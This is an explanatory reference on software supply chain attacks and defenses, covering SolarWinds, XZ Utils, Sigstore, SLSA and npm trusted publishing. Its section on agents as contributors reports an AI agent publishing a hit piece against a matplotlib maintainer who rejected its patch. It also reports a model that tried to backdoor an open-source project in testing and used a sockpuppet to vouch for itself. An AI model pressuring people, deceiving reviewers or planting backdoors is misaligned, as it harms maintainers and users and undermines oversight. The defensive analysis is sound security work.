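# AI agents as software supply chain attackers, and which defenses hold up

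## How software reaches the machines that run it

A software supply chain attack compromises software by tampering with the parts that go into it or with the channel that delivers it. The attacker alters a shared library, a build server or a download that the victim already planned to fetch, and the victim's machine then runs the attacker's code with the victim's permissions. People carried out these attacks for years without AI. In 2026 AI agents did so too, some during AI laboratories' own tests and some while used by criminals. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through tools over many steps without a person approving each one. Whether a defense stops a supply chain attack depends largely on where the tampering happens between the programmer and the user.

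### From source code to a user's machine

Take a small Python program that renames photographs by the date in each file. Its author keeps the source code, the text that programmers write and read, in a repository, which records every change. The author is the program's maintainer, meaning someone entitled to change a project's code or publish its releases. A program can have several maintainers, and anyone who runs it trusts all of them, as well as trusting the company that hosts the repository to keep everyone else from changing it.

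The program relies on a separate package to read image files, and its author declares that package as a dependency. The package has dependencies of its own, which the author's tools usually install automatically. The user therefore trusts the maintainers of all these packages, most of whom the author has never heard of.

The build then turns source code into an artifact, which is any file that a build produces or a user installs, such as a package, a program, a container image (a program bundled with the system files it needs) or a model file. Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes two usual artifacts for a Python project: a source distribution, which may need a further build step on the user's machine, and a "wheel", which the install tool just unpacks. A lone author can make both on a laptop. Many projects instead use a build pipeline, an automated service that builds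 the artifact and often publishes it, which adds more parties to trust. *Terminology*, from the public standard Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), includes in a build platform all the software, hardware, people and organizations that must work faithfully for the build to come out right. SLSA grades how trustworthy an artifact's provenance is. Provenance is a signed record of which source code, build service and instructions produced the artifact.

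The author or the pipeline then uploads the artifact to a package registry, a public service from which developers' tools download shared code. JavaScript has npm, Python has PyPI and Ruby has RubyGems. Model hubs such as Hugging Face do the same job for trained AI models and datasets. A registry accepts a new version from anyone with the right credential, which for a long time meant a password or a stored token. Trusted publishing instead lets a named build pipeline publish with short-lived credentials.

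*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that the npm registry did not systematically vet packages or require them to link to a public source repository. A user could therefore review a project's source code on GitHub, find nothing wrong, and then install a package that contained different code.

Finally, a user requests the program by name, and the registry looks up which file that name refers to. The name stays the same for years, but publishing a new version changes the file it refers to. SLSA treats the package name as the primary security boundary because anyone who can make that change controls what the package's users receive.

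According to *Secure installs* in the manual for pip, Python's standard install tool, a default installation does nothing to protect against remote tampering and involves running arbitrary code from the packages. PyPI does supply a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, which pip checks against the download. But the hash comes from the same place as the file, so it catches a corrupted download and is little use against an attacker who controls that source. Users can record hashes in advance and turn on a mode in which pip requires files to match them. Artifact signing goes further by attaching a cryptographic signature that shows who vouched for a file and that it has not changed since.

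In pip's published user research on security, one participant said they rarely audited code: "Most of the time I rely on the opinions of the community." Other users expected pip and PyPI to protect them from malicious packages. Each party can reasonably assume that another is checking the code.

### Why one bad component reaches so many machines

*Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) defines a program's supply chain as including the supply chains of all its dependencies, both direct and indirect. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that npm packages with any dependencies had a median of two direct ones, but half had at least 21 when indirect ones were included. Using data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

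Attackers like dependency networks because controlling one widely used package gives them a route into the software that depends on it, so they don't need to find victims individually. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) reports over 4 million packages on npm and more than 763,000 on PyPI, and gives the example of a JavaScript package with five methods and 829,914 dependents.

In 2016, the removal of left-pad, a tiny npm package, broke more than five thousand others, over 2% of the registry at the time. Some of their maintainers had not known that they depended on it. Left-pad was not malicious, but malicious code would have spread through the same dependencies. Because so many packages depend on a small group of maintainers, defenders can reduce much of the risk by focusing on that group. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the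 risk from compromised maintainers.

A poisoned file does no harm until something runs it, and for most of npm's history, installing a package was enough to do that. An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when the package is installed. Some packages legitimately need one, for instance to compile a component for the user's type of machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that npm ran these scripts with the user's full privileges before the user had called any of the package's code, and that only 2.2% of packages declare one. That figure understates the risk, because npm also ran the scripts of indirect dependencies. GitHub, which owns npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). Version 12 of npm, whose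 release The Hacker News (2026) reported in July, runs dependencies' install scripts only where the user has allowed them.

That closes the quickest route to execution but leaves a slower one open, because a package's code can still run when someone uses the package. Zimmermann and colleagues found that any third-party package on Node.js, the usual platform for JavaScript outside the browser, could access the file system and the network. Attackers already use the slower route. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that avoided install scripts and had millions of downloads before its removal.

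Projects often accept any compatible version of a dependency, so the next installation picks up whatever the maintainer, or someone posing as the maintainer, published last. Build pipelines install these packages without anyone watching. Nesbitt, who writes a weekly roundup on package managers, reports the programmer Simon Heath's argument that this automatic fetching lets a poisoned release spread at the speed of build pipelines. Heath would have projects keep copies of all their dependencies in their own repositories, which few will want to do.

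A milder remedy is a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every dependency until someone chooses to update. It holds back security fixes along with malicious releases. Another is a cooldown, which refuses package versions younger than a set age. In July 2026, GitHub made a cooldown the default for Dependabot, its service that proposes dependency updates. Ordinary updates now wait until a release is three days old, while security updates go through at once. GitHub reasoned that attackers "rely on speed" and hope many projects will pull in a malicious release before anyone notices it.

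Attackers often use these machines to get more credentials. In the campaigns that GitHub describes, malware on a developer's computer or in a build pipeline looks for passwords and tokens, which the attackers then use to publish malicious versions of more packages.

### Four points of attack

*Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) lists 117 attack vectors and 33 safeguards. Four points on the route are enough to classify most attacks: the source code, the build, the credential that permits publishing, and the name a user asks for.

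An attack on the source tampers with the code that software is built from. In March 2021, someone pushed two malicious changes into the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of two of its maintainers. The project found and reverted both before they went into production, as TechSpot (2021) reported. The maintainers first suspected that someone had broken into their server, but PHP later withdrew that explanation. Access logs showed that the attacker had logged in with passwords, through a route that one of the maintainers had not known was open. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a table of known attacks, still attributes the incident to a server break-in.

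The best-known attack on a build targeted the software company SolarWinds. Intruders planted a program on its build platform, and the program added malicious behavior during each build. This behavior wasn't in the source code, so a reviewer who read only that code would not have found it.

In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's publishing credential to attack ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The maintainer had reused a password and had not turned on two-factor authentication, so the attacker was able to take over their npm account and publish malicious versions of two packages. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), a user reported the more widely known package 37 minutes after it appeared, and npm removed it 80 minutes later. Until then, the package's install script sent the attacker a file that typically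 holds publishing tokens. npm then revoked every token across the registry that had been issued before a cutoff that day.

Attackers can get malicious code installed without breaking into anything if they publish it under a name that people or tools confuse with a legitimate package. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, distributed one of its packages from its own index, and in December 2022 someone registered the same name on PyPI. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux over five days received the malicious package, which was built to upload sensitive data from their machines (PyTorch, 2022). The researcher Alex Birsan had already publicly demonstrated this weakness against Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, and had collected over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it (Willison, 2021). Other attackers rely on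 typing errors or subtler kinds of confusion. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites a study by Neupane and colleagues that distinguished 13 kinds of name confusion across 1,232 documented attacks.

Defenses tend to cover only some of these points. Provenance can reveal that a file did not come from the expected source code and build service, which helps when an attacker uploads a substitute with a stolen token. The SLSA specification says it does not directly address a producer who is malicious from the start, or a user who requests a package by the wrong name. Real attacks also move from one point to another, as when an intruder breaks into a build pipeline to steal a publishing credential.

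### Three roles for AI

News reports about "AI supply chain attacks" run together situations that have different causes and call for different remedies.

An agent sometimes carries out an attack while pursuing a task that someone gave it for another reason. For example, a laboratory might give an agent a security exercise, and the agent might publish a malicious package on a real registry to reach its goal. In such cases the laboratory's containment matters as much as the registry's defenses, because the laboratory meant no harm and could have kept the agent off the public internet.

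In other cases, a criminal uses agents as tools. The criminal supplies the motive and may also supply the targets and stolen accounts. How much the AI contributes varies widely. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's assessment that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. This is evidence that attackers use AI to write or disguise code, but it is not nearly enough to show that an agent ran the operation.

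The victim's own agent can also install or run something harmful while trying to help. Developers now let coding agents choose and install dependencies, so safeguards that rely on a person pausing to think may no longer work. Nesbitt notes that the trust prompt in Composer, PHP's package manager, is easy to clear "from a coding agent on autopilot". Language models also sometimes invent package names, which is risky because the name determines what a user receives.

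Agents also have their own supply chain. People extend them with "skills", bundles of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found 3,413 skills that depend, directly or indirectly, on Axios, a popular npm package that has had malicious releases. About 98% of them depended on it only indirectly, often because an install instruction named no version and so accepted whichever was available. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) points out that the danger in a skill can also lie in its plain-language instructions, which a scanner built to find malicious code is not designed to check.

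None of the historical attacks above needed AI, so using an agent does not by itself make an attack new. But automation might reduce the effort each attempt takes, which could make obscure packages worth attacking. If attempts multiply, a filter that was good enough might no longer be. A scanner that misses 1% of malicious packages lets through one if attackers upload a hundred, and a hundred if they upload ten thousand. Agents also do not get bored, so one might spend months earning a maintainer's trust, as a few human attackers have. In 2018, ESLint's users and npm's staff took about two hours to find and remove a bad release, and it is unclear how much an agent could do in that time.

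## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: attacks on a build system and on maintainer trust

The SolarWinds and XZ Utils attackers each spent more than a year preparing before any user received their malicious code. Both got it into official releases with valid signatures, so users who checked where their software came from would have found nothing wrong. The SolarWinds attack required a lot of skilled engineering, while the XZ Utils attack required patience and the trust of one tired volunteer. How much AI agents change the danger depends on which of these they can supply.

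### SolarWinds: a backdoor added during the build

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. Many US federal agencies ran Orion, so anyone who could tamper with it had a way into their systems. The federal government later confirmed that the intruder was Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

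In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May, SolarWinds had evidence that the intruders had been inside its email and software development systems since about January 2019, but it still did not know how they had got in. It suspected an unknown flaw in a third-party product, a guessed password or a trick played on an employee.

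In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to an Orion build to test whether it would reach the finished product. On February 20, 2020, they began inserting a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) that investigators named SUNBURST. Because they tampered only with the build, the source code repository stayed clean. SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it in ordinary updates between March and June. Senator Marco Rubio observed at a February 2021 hearing (transcript published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing*, 2022) that the operation exploited standard security advice, since customers who installed updates, as experts tell everyone to do, got the backdoor.

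News reports often gave the number of hacked customers as 18,000, which is far too high. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the company's first filing, which said that SolarWinds had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. The company's May 2021 update described the 18,000 as downloads. Some of those customers never installed the file, and others ran it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but others arrived at similar ones. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, told the senators that Microsoft had identified about 60 victims and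 that the government reportedly knew of about 100.

Nobody found the backdoor through routine checks of the update. SolarWinds later identified two customer complaints from before the discovery that were probably connected to the backdoor. SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security firms all investigated one of the complaints without finding the cause.

FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, recounts that in late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this whenever they buy a new phone, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee hadn't registered one. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. The oldest trace of the intruders was on a SolarWinds server, so the team took apart the Orion software,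 which Mandia told the Senate was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". The update contained 18,000 files, and the team had to deal with over a million lines of machine instructions.

FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the backdoor the next day, about nine months after the first affected release. It also worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy to trigger a feature in the code that stopped the backdoor from operating, but this did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already established themselves. The attack was finally detected because someone at one victim investigated an ordinary login alert.

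### What the SolarWinds intruders spent

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same Senate hearing that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. Microsoft based this figure on the engineering steps it saw across its affected customers, and it is a rough guess for the whole campaign, including the tampering with Orion. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) notes that the attackers had compromised some of Microsoft's own cloud platforms, which gave the company some incentive to describe them as formidable. Still, most criminal groups could not assemble even a tenth as many engineers.

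AI agents could do a good part of this labor, because much of it is programming and reading. But more labor might not have produced more victims. The attackers may have hacked only a small share of customers because each intrusion took a lot of work. Rubio said that they had prepared separate infrastructure and methods for each victim. Or they may have deliberately held back. Mandia thought this group cared more about staying hidden than about completing its mission, and every extra victim was another chance for an alert like FireEye's. If he is right, a spy agency with AI agents would behave much as this one did. A less careful attacker might use agents to exploit many more of the 18,000 customers, and would probably get caught sooner.

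SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. This resembles reproducible builds, in which independent parties build the same source code and check that the artifacts are identical. SLSA's provenance rules address the same weakness.

The government responded with a 2021 executive order that covered many areas of federal cybersecurity. According to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, the order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, with SolarWinds as its first subject. GAO found that agencies were often slow to share information during the response, and that some had kept too few records to show what the intruders had done.

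Comparing builds helps only if the source code and the people who prepare it for release can be trusted, which was not the case in the XZ Utils attack, where the attacker prepared the releases.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora are widely used distributions, which are complete operating systems built from Linux and many other programs. All three had modified their remote login software in a way that made it depend indirectly on part of XZ. Whoever controlled XZ could therefore tamper with logins on many servers.

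On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan proposed a small, harmless change to the project's code. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), compiled from public records, shows that more changes followed over the next months. They look fine even in retrospect.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded people that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin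 hand the project over. A week later Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox lists only seven messages from Kumar and Ens, spread over two months. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Cox concludes that the attacker probably invented these people to push Collin into giving up control.

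By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Two days later, they arranged to receive the bug reports that Google's automated testing service produced for XZ. In January 2024, they moved the project's website to hosting they controlled. The attacker now ran most of the channels an outsider might have used to raise an alarm.

On February 24, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in files that reviewers seldom read, and the code that activated it was only in the release files, not in the public repository. On an affected server, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

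The distributions still had to adopt the new version, so the attacker lobbied them. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer and later filed a request with Ubuntu, while accounts that look fake pressed Debian to update. On February 29, a developer who did not know about the backdoor proposed a change to another Linux component to trim unneeded dependencies. It would have cut the link between XZ and remote logins. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker saw the change coming and sped up.

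### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund was running a development version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, then realized that the project's own releases contained the backdoor. He told Debian privately on March 28 and posted a public warning the next day, in which he said that he was not a security researcher.

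A standard tool had come close to exposing the attack more than three weeks earlier. From March 4, a program that checks for memory errors gave warnings on Red Hat's systems that pointed to the entry to the backdoor. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix and then a new release. The warnings were correct, but people naturally relied on the maintainer to explain them.

By the time Freund posted, 34 days after the first bad release, the backdoor had reached Debian's development and testing versions, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Freund wrote that distributions had not yet widely adopted the affected versions, and that those that had were mostly pre-releases. Arch Linux had also packaged an affected version, but its login software did not load XZ. Neither Freund nor Cox reports that the attacker broke into any machine through the backdoor.

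Luck explains much of that outcome, but the distributions' caution also mattered. They test new versions for a long time before giving them to most users, which works as a cooldown. The three-day wait that GitHub now applies to routine dependency updates would have expired a month before Freund's warning.

Signatures gave no protection against the XZ Utils backdoor, because the attacker was a maintainer entitled to sign releases. Collin says on his page *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed both bad releases. The account was Jia Tan's own, so there was no other owner who might notice and object, as there would be if an attacker had stolen it.

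### What the XZ attacker spent

The XZ attack mostly took time. The seven emails took almost no effort and the patches were modest, but the attacker also had to do more than two years of useful, courteous work under one name, with no guarantee that Collin would ever hand over control or that the backdoor would survive. Few human attackers would take that risk, and those who did could try it on only a handful of projects. An agent can write patches and answer email cheaply, and its operator spends very little while waiting. In theory, this makes the XZ attack easier to automate than the SolarWinds attack.

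Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the public repository instead of the release files, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change. Users then run code built from the source that reviewers can read, so an attacker has to put the whole backdoor where others might see it. This is an improvement, but the XZ repository held most of the malicious code for about five weeks without anyone noticing.

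Researchers have proposed checks on contributors. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recommends requiring several people to approve changes and using software to flag unusual behavior by contributors. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarizes a government meeting on supply chain security where participants stressed the need to know who develops a piece of software. Knowing a name would have achieved little against Jia Tan, who used a consistent one and had a good record. Requiring a second approval would have offered some protection, because Jia Tan would have needed Collin to approve changes. But Cox notes that Collin may have approved one of Jia Tan's sabotaged changes without spotting the flaw.

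### Agents as open-source contributors

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh recognized the account as an agent and rejected the change. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh immediately saw the security implications and described himself as a "supply chain gatekeeper".

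How far the agent acted on its own remains uncertain. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) finds from its public activity that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that no person was directing each step, but it can't show what instructions the agent started with. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, but nobody has confirmed his account.

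The operator's setup also made the agent harder to supervise. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. He also left it running for six days after the attack appeared.

Reports from the same month describe another agent account, Kai Gritun, which sent many code contributions to open-source projects. Neither agent was shown to be attempting a backdoor, but they publicly did some of the things that Jia Tan and the accounts around Jia Tan had done.

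Agents have shown some of what the XZ attack required. They can produce many contributions, and one put personal pressure on a maintainer who had rejected its contribution, though the pressure failed. Collin, who was unwell and working alone, had faced what looked like several independent users who agreed with each other. Shambaugh faced a single account he already knew was an agent, and he had the time and knowledge to answer it publicly the same day. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. Neither case shows an agent keeping up a believable identity for two years, and agents of this kind are too new for anyone to have seen that.

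A later case did involve a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model spent 34 hours on the attempt during a test and, when challenged, used a sockpuppet (a false second identity) to vouch for itself. Jia Tan's supporters had served the same purpose. But 34 hours is too short to earn a maintainer's trust, so the case is stronger evidence that an agent will deceive people than that it can carry out a long campaign.

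Agents may also be making maintainers more vulnerable without attacking them. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, March 2026) reported that autonomous agents were flooding maintainers, many of whom were already struggling to keep up, with poor-quality security reports. An overloaded maintainer has less time to read a patch closely and more reason to welcome a helpful stranger, as Collin did.

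Projects have begun to restrict outside contributions. Toomore Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (2026) notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports, and that GitHub now lets maintainers limit who may propose changes. Chiang argues that these measures address the number of contributions but not the problem of trust. Such limits would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which came from an account the project already trusted.

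*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests asking newcomers for small signs of real engagement, such as explaining their changes and responding to review, and letting a good reputation carry over between projects. It acknowledges that if AI tools judge those signs, agents can fake them as easily as they produce the contributions. Jia Tan would have passed such a test anyway, because he explained changes and answered questions for two years. Chiang prefers more capacity for review and tighter control over permissions. For XZ, that would have meant a second honest maintainer with enough time to compare the release files with the repository.

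## What signatures and build provenance prove

A second XZ maintainer would have had to compare the release files with the repository by hand. Registries and build services now offer controls that automate some of this work. Each control lets a user check a claim about a file, such as that nobody has changed it since its author signed it, or that a particular pipeline built it from particular source code, but none checks whether the code is harmful.

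### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and making another file with the same hash as the original would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could manage. A user who knows the right hash can therefore get the file from anywhere, even an attacker's server, and still detect a substitute. But, as with PyPI's hashes, this fails if the hash also comes from the attacker.

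A signer keeps a private key secret and makes the matching public key available to anyone. To sign a file, the signer's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly this file, but not who that person was or whether they had read the code.

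Users also have to find out which public key belongs to which project, and maintainers have to protect their private keys for years. PyPI used to let maintainers upload signatures made with PGP, an encryption system from the 1990s. It stopped in 2023, after an audit found that users could meaningfully verify only about a third of the keys that maintainers had recently used.

### Sigstore: short-lived certificates and a public log

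Sigstore, a free service launched in 2021, lets people sign software without having to keep a private key safe between signatures. The signer's software creates a new key pair for each signature. The signer then logs in through a company such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token confirming the account. A build pipeline can get a similar token from its build service without anyone logging in. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account or pipeline for ten minutes. The software signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key, so an attacker who breaks into the machine later can't steal it.

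A user who installs the package a year later can still verify its signature, even though the certificate lasted only ten minutes. The user only needs to know that the certificate was valid when the package was signed, and the log also provides evidence of when that was.

The log's operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without being detected. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one, the top hash, is left. Changing any entry would change the top hash, and outsiders keep copies of it. Proving that a log of *n* entries includes a particular one takes only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

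An attacker who obtains a certificate in a maintainer's name leaves a public record in the log, which the maintainer can find. The log does not prevent anyone from signing malware, and it helps only if somebody is watching it, which a volunteer with a small project probably isn't doing.

### in-toto attestations and The Update Framework

A plain signature shows who signed a file, but not what they were claiming about it. The in-toto project provides a standard format for signed claims about software, called attestations. An attestation contains the hashes of one or more files, the type of claim, and the claim itself, such as a test result or the file's provenance. The signature covers all of these, so nobody can move a claim from one file to another without invalidating the signature.

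in-toto's original design goes further. The project's owner signs a plan that lists every step a release must go through, who may perform each step and which files should pass from one to the next. Each step then produces a signed record of the hashes going in and coming out. A user's software can check the whole chain and notice, for example, that a file changed between testing and packaging. npm and PyPI have adopted the format for claims but do not require such plans. SLSA recommends formats of its own for provenance and for a "verification summary", in which one party vouches that it has already done the checks, but it does not insist on them.

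A correct signature can also be out of date. An attacker who controls a download server could keep offering last year's version of a program, properly signed, because it has a flaw that the current version fixes. The Update Framework, which Justin Samuel and three colleagues set out in 2010, deals with this by dividing authority among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys that the other roles use. Its holders normally keep their own keys offline, and a change needs signatures from several of them.
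- The targets role signs the hashes of the files that users may install.
- The snapshot role signs a list of which records are current, so that an attacker cannot mix old records with new ones.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The user's software rejects any record that has expired or is older than one it has already seen. The timestamp key must stay online, so it is the easiest to steal, but a thief who had only that key could at most delay updates. Sigstore users rely on The Update Framework to fetch the keys they need to check Sigstore's certificates and log.

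### SLSA's build levels and source track

Provenance is only as trustworthy as the machine that generated it, and SLSA grades it on that basis. The current version of the standard, SLSA 1.2, defines four Build levels.

Level 0 means there is no provenance, or none that meets the standard. At Level 1, provenance exists but may be incomplete and unsigned. It can catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge".

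At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the provenance, so any change to the finished file will show. This level also requires someone on the user's side to check that the provenance is authentic.

Level 3 guards against tampering during the build. The build service must prevent separate runs from influencing one another, even within one project, and must keep its signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. Otherwise, malicious code in a build could use the key to sign false provenance. According to SLSA, forging Level 3 provenance takes a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That may not remain true if AI agents make such vulnerabilities much easier to find.

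SLSA 1.0 left out source code to focus on builds, and version 1.2 brought it back as a separate track. The track's first level requires only version control. According to SLSA's *Source*, the second level adds a reliable history and signed evidence of how each revision was created, and the third requires the hosting service to enforce the project's own rules continuously. The fourth requires two trusted people to review every change to protected parts of the repository.

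This fourth level is the only part of SLSA aimed directly at attackers like Jia Tan, and it is far from certain to work. An early SLSA table of threats includes a case in which researchers deliberately submitted flawed changes to Linux, and two-person review caught most but not all of them.

A package's SLSA level covers only that package, so its dependencies may have no provenance. A working draft, SLSA's *What's new*, adds a track for managing the risk from dependencies and another for checking the build service's own components, but it may still change.

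### Trusted publishing

Signatures and provenance help only the people who check them. Trusted publishing applies earlier, when the registry decides whether to accept a new version. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

A maintainer tells the registry which repository, and which build instructions in it, may publish the package. When the pipeline runs, its build service gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and build instructions being used. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) explains that the registry accepts the package only if these details match what the maintainer entered. On npm, the pipeline then receives a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

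A project that publishes only this way has no stored token for someone like the ESLint attacker to steal. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the "number one thing" people can do to disrupt these attacks.

Turning on trusted publishing does not disable the older, less secure ways to publish. According to npm's documentation, the registry still accepts ordinary tokens and manual publishing unless the maintainer forbids tokens in a separate setting, which npm strongly recommends.

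Trusted publishing also makes the pipeline more valuable to an attacker. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, says that publishing from a pipeline centralizes releases but adds risk. For security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, it favors publishing by hand, even though this is slower and requires maintainers to protect credentials on their own computers.

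On June 1, 2026, an attacker took over a Red Hat maintainer's account and used the company's own trusted pipeline to publish more than 30 of its npm packages with a worm that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that every trust control passed and that the packages had valid SLSA provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance that September. The malicious releases of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, also had valid provenance. The provenance in these cases was genuine because the official pipelines had built the packages, though on behalf of an attacker.

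### Checking one file, step by step

Suppose the photo-renaming program from the start of this reference now has a pipeline on GitHub that builds each release and signs its provenance through Sigstore. A careful user downloads the latest version and runs a program to verify it. Verification programs differ in the order of the middle steps, but a typical one works like this:

1. It obtains Sigstore's current keys through The Update Framework and rejects them if they have expired or lack enough signatures.
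2. It checks that Sigstore issued the certificate that came with the provenance.
3. It checks that the public log contains the signature, and that the signing took place during the certificate's ten minutes.
4. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the provenance.
5. It hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash in the provenance.
6. It compares the repository and build instructions in the certificate with the ones that the user expects for this program.
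7. It reads the rest of the provenance and checks that the build service, the source code and any settings are what they should be.

The first four steps show that the provenance is authentic, and the fifth shows that it belongs to this file. An attacker's package can pass all five, because anyone can set up a repository and obtain authentic provenance for what they build there. The last two steps connect the file to the right project. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, someone copies a project's official source, changes it and requests a build of the altered copy. The build service accurately records where the code came from, and the user's software rejects the file because the source is not the official repository it expects.

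If every check passes, the user knows that the official pipeline built this exact file from a particular revision of the official source code, assuming that GitHub and Sigstore are honest and uncompromised. The checks don't show whether that revision or its dependencies are safe, or whether the person who started the pipeline was authorized to do so.

The user's software also needs to know in advance which repository a package should be built from. It could get this from the registry's page for the package, but then the user is trusting the registry. It could get it from the previous release, but that fails if the first release the user installed was already bad. A large company can keep its own list of expected repositories, but few individuals would.

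### The npm flaw of October 2026

A registry that offers trusted publishing has the same problem, since it must record which repository may publish each package. In October 2026 it emerged that npm had been identifying repositories by name, and a name can pass to a new owner. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the tokens that pipelines present, but npm did not check the number.

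Bloom Security found the flaw and confirmed it on its own package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so most were obscure. An attacker could have published a malicious release with valid provenance without stealing any credentials.

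In terms of the example above, every cryptographic check would have worked, but the expectation would have been wrong. Stronger signatures or a higher SLSA build level would not have helped, because the weakness was in npm's record of the project's identity.

npm's documentation describes the fix. A new trusted publishing arrangement now has to produce a successful release within two days or it expires. The first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity", and from then on a new owner of the name gets nothing. A maintainer who wants to publish from a different repository has to set up a new arrangement.

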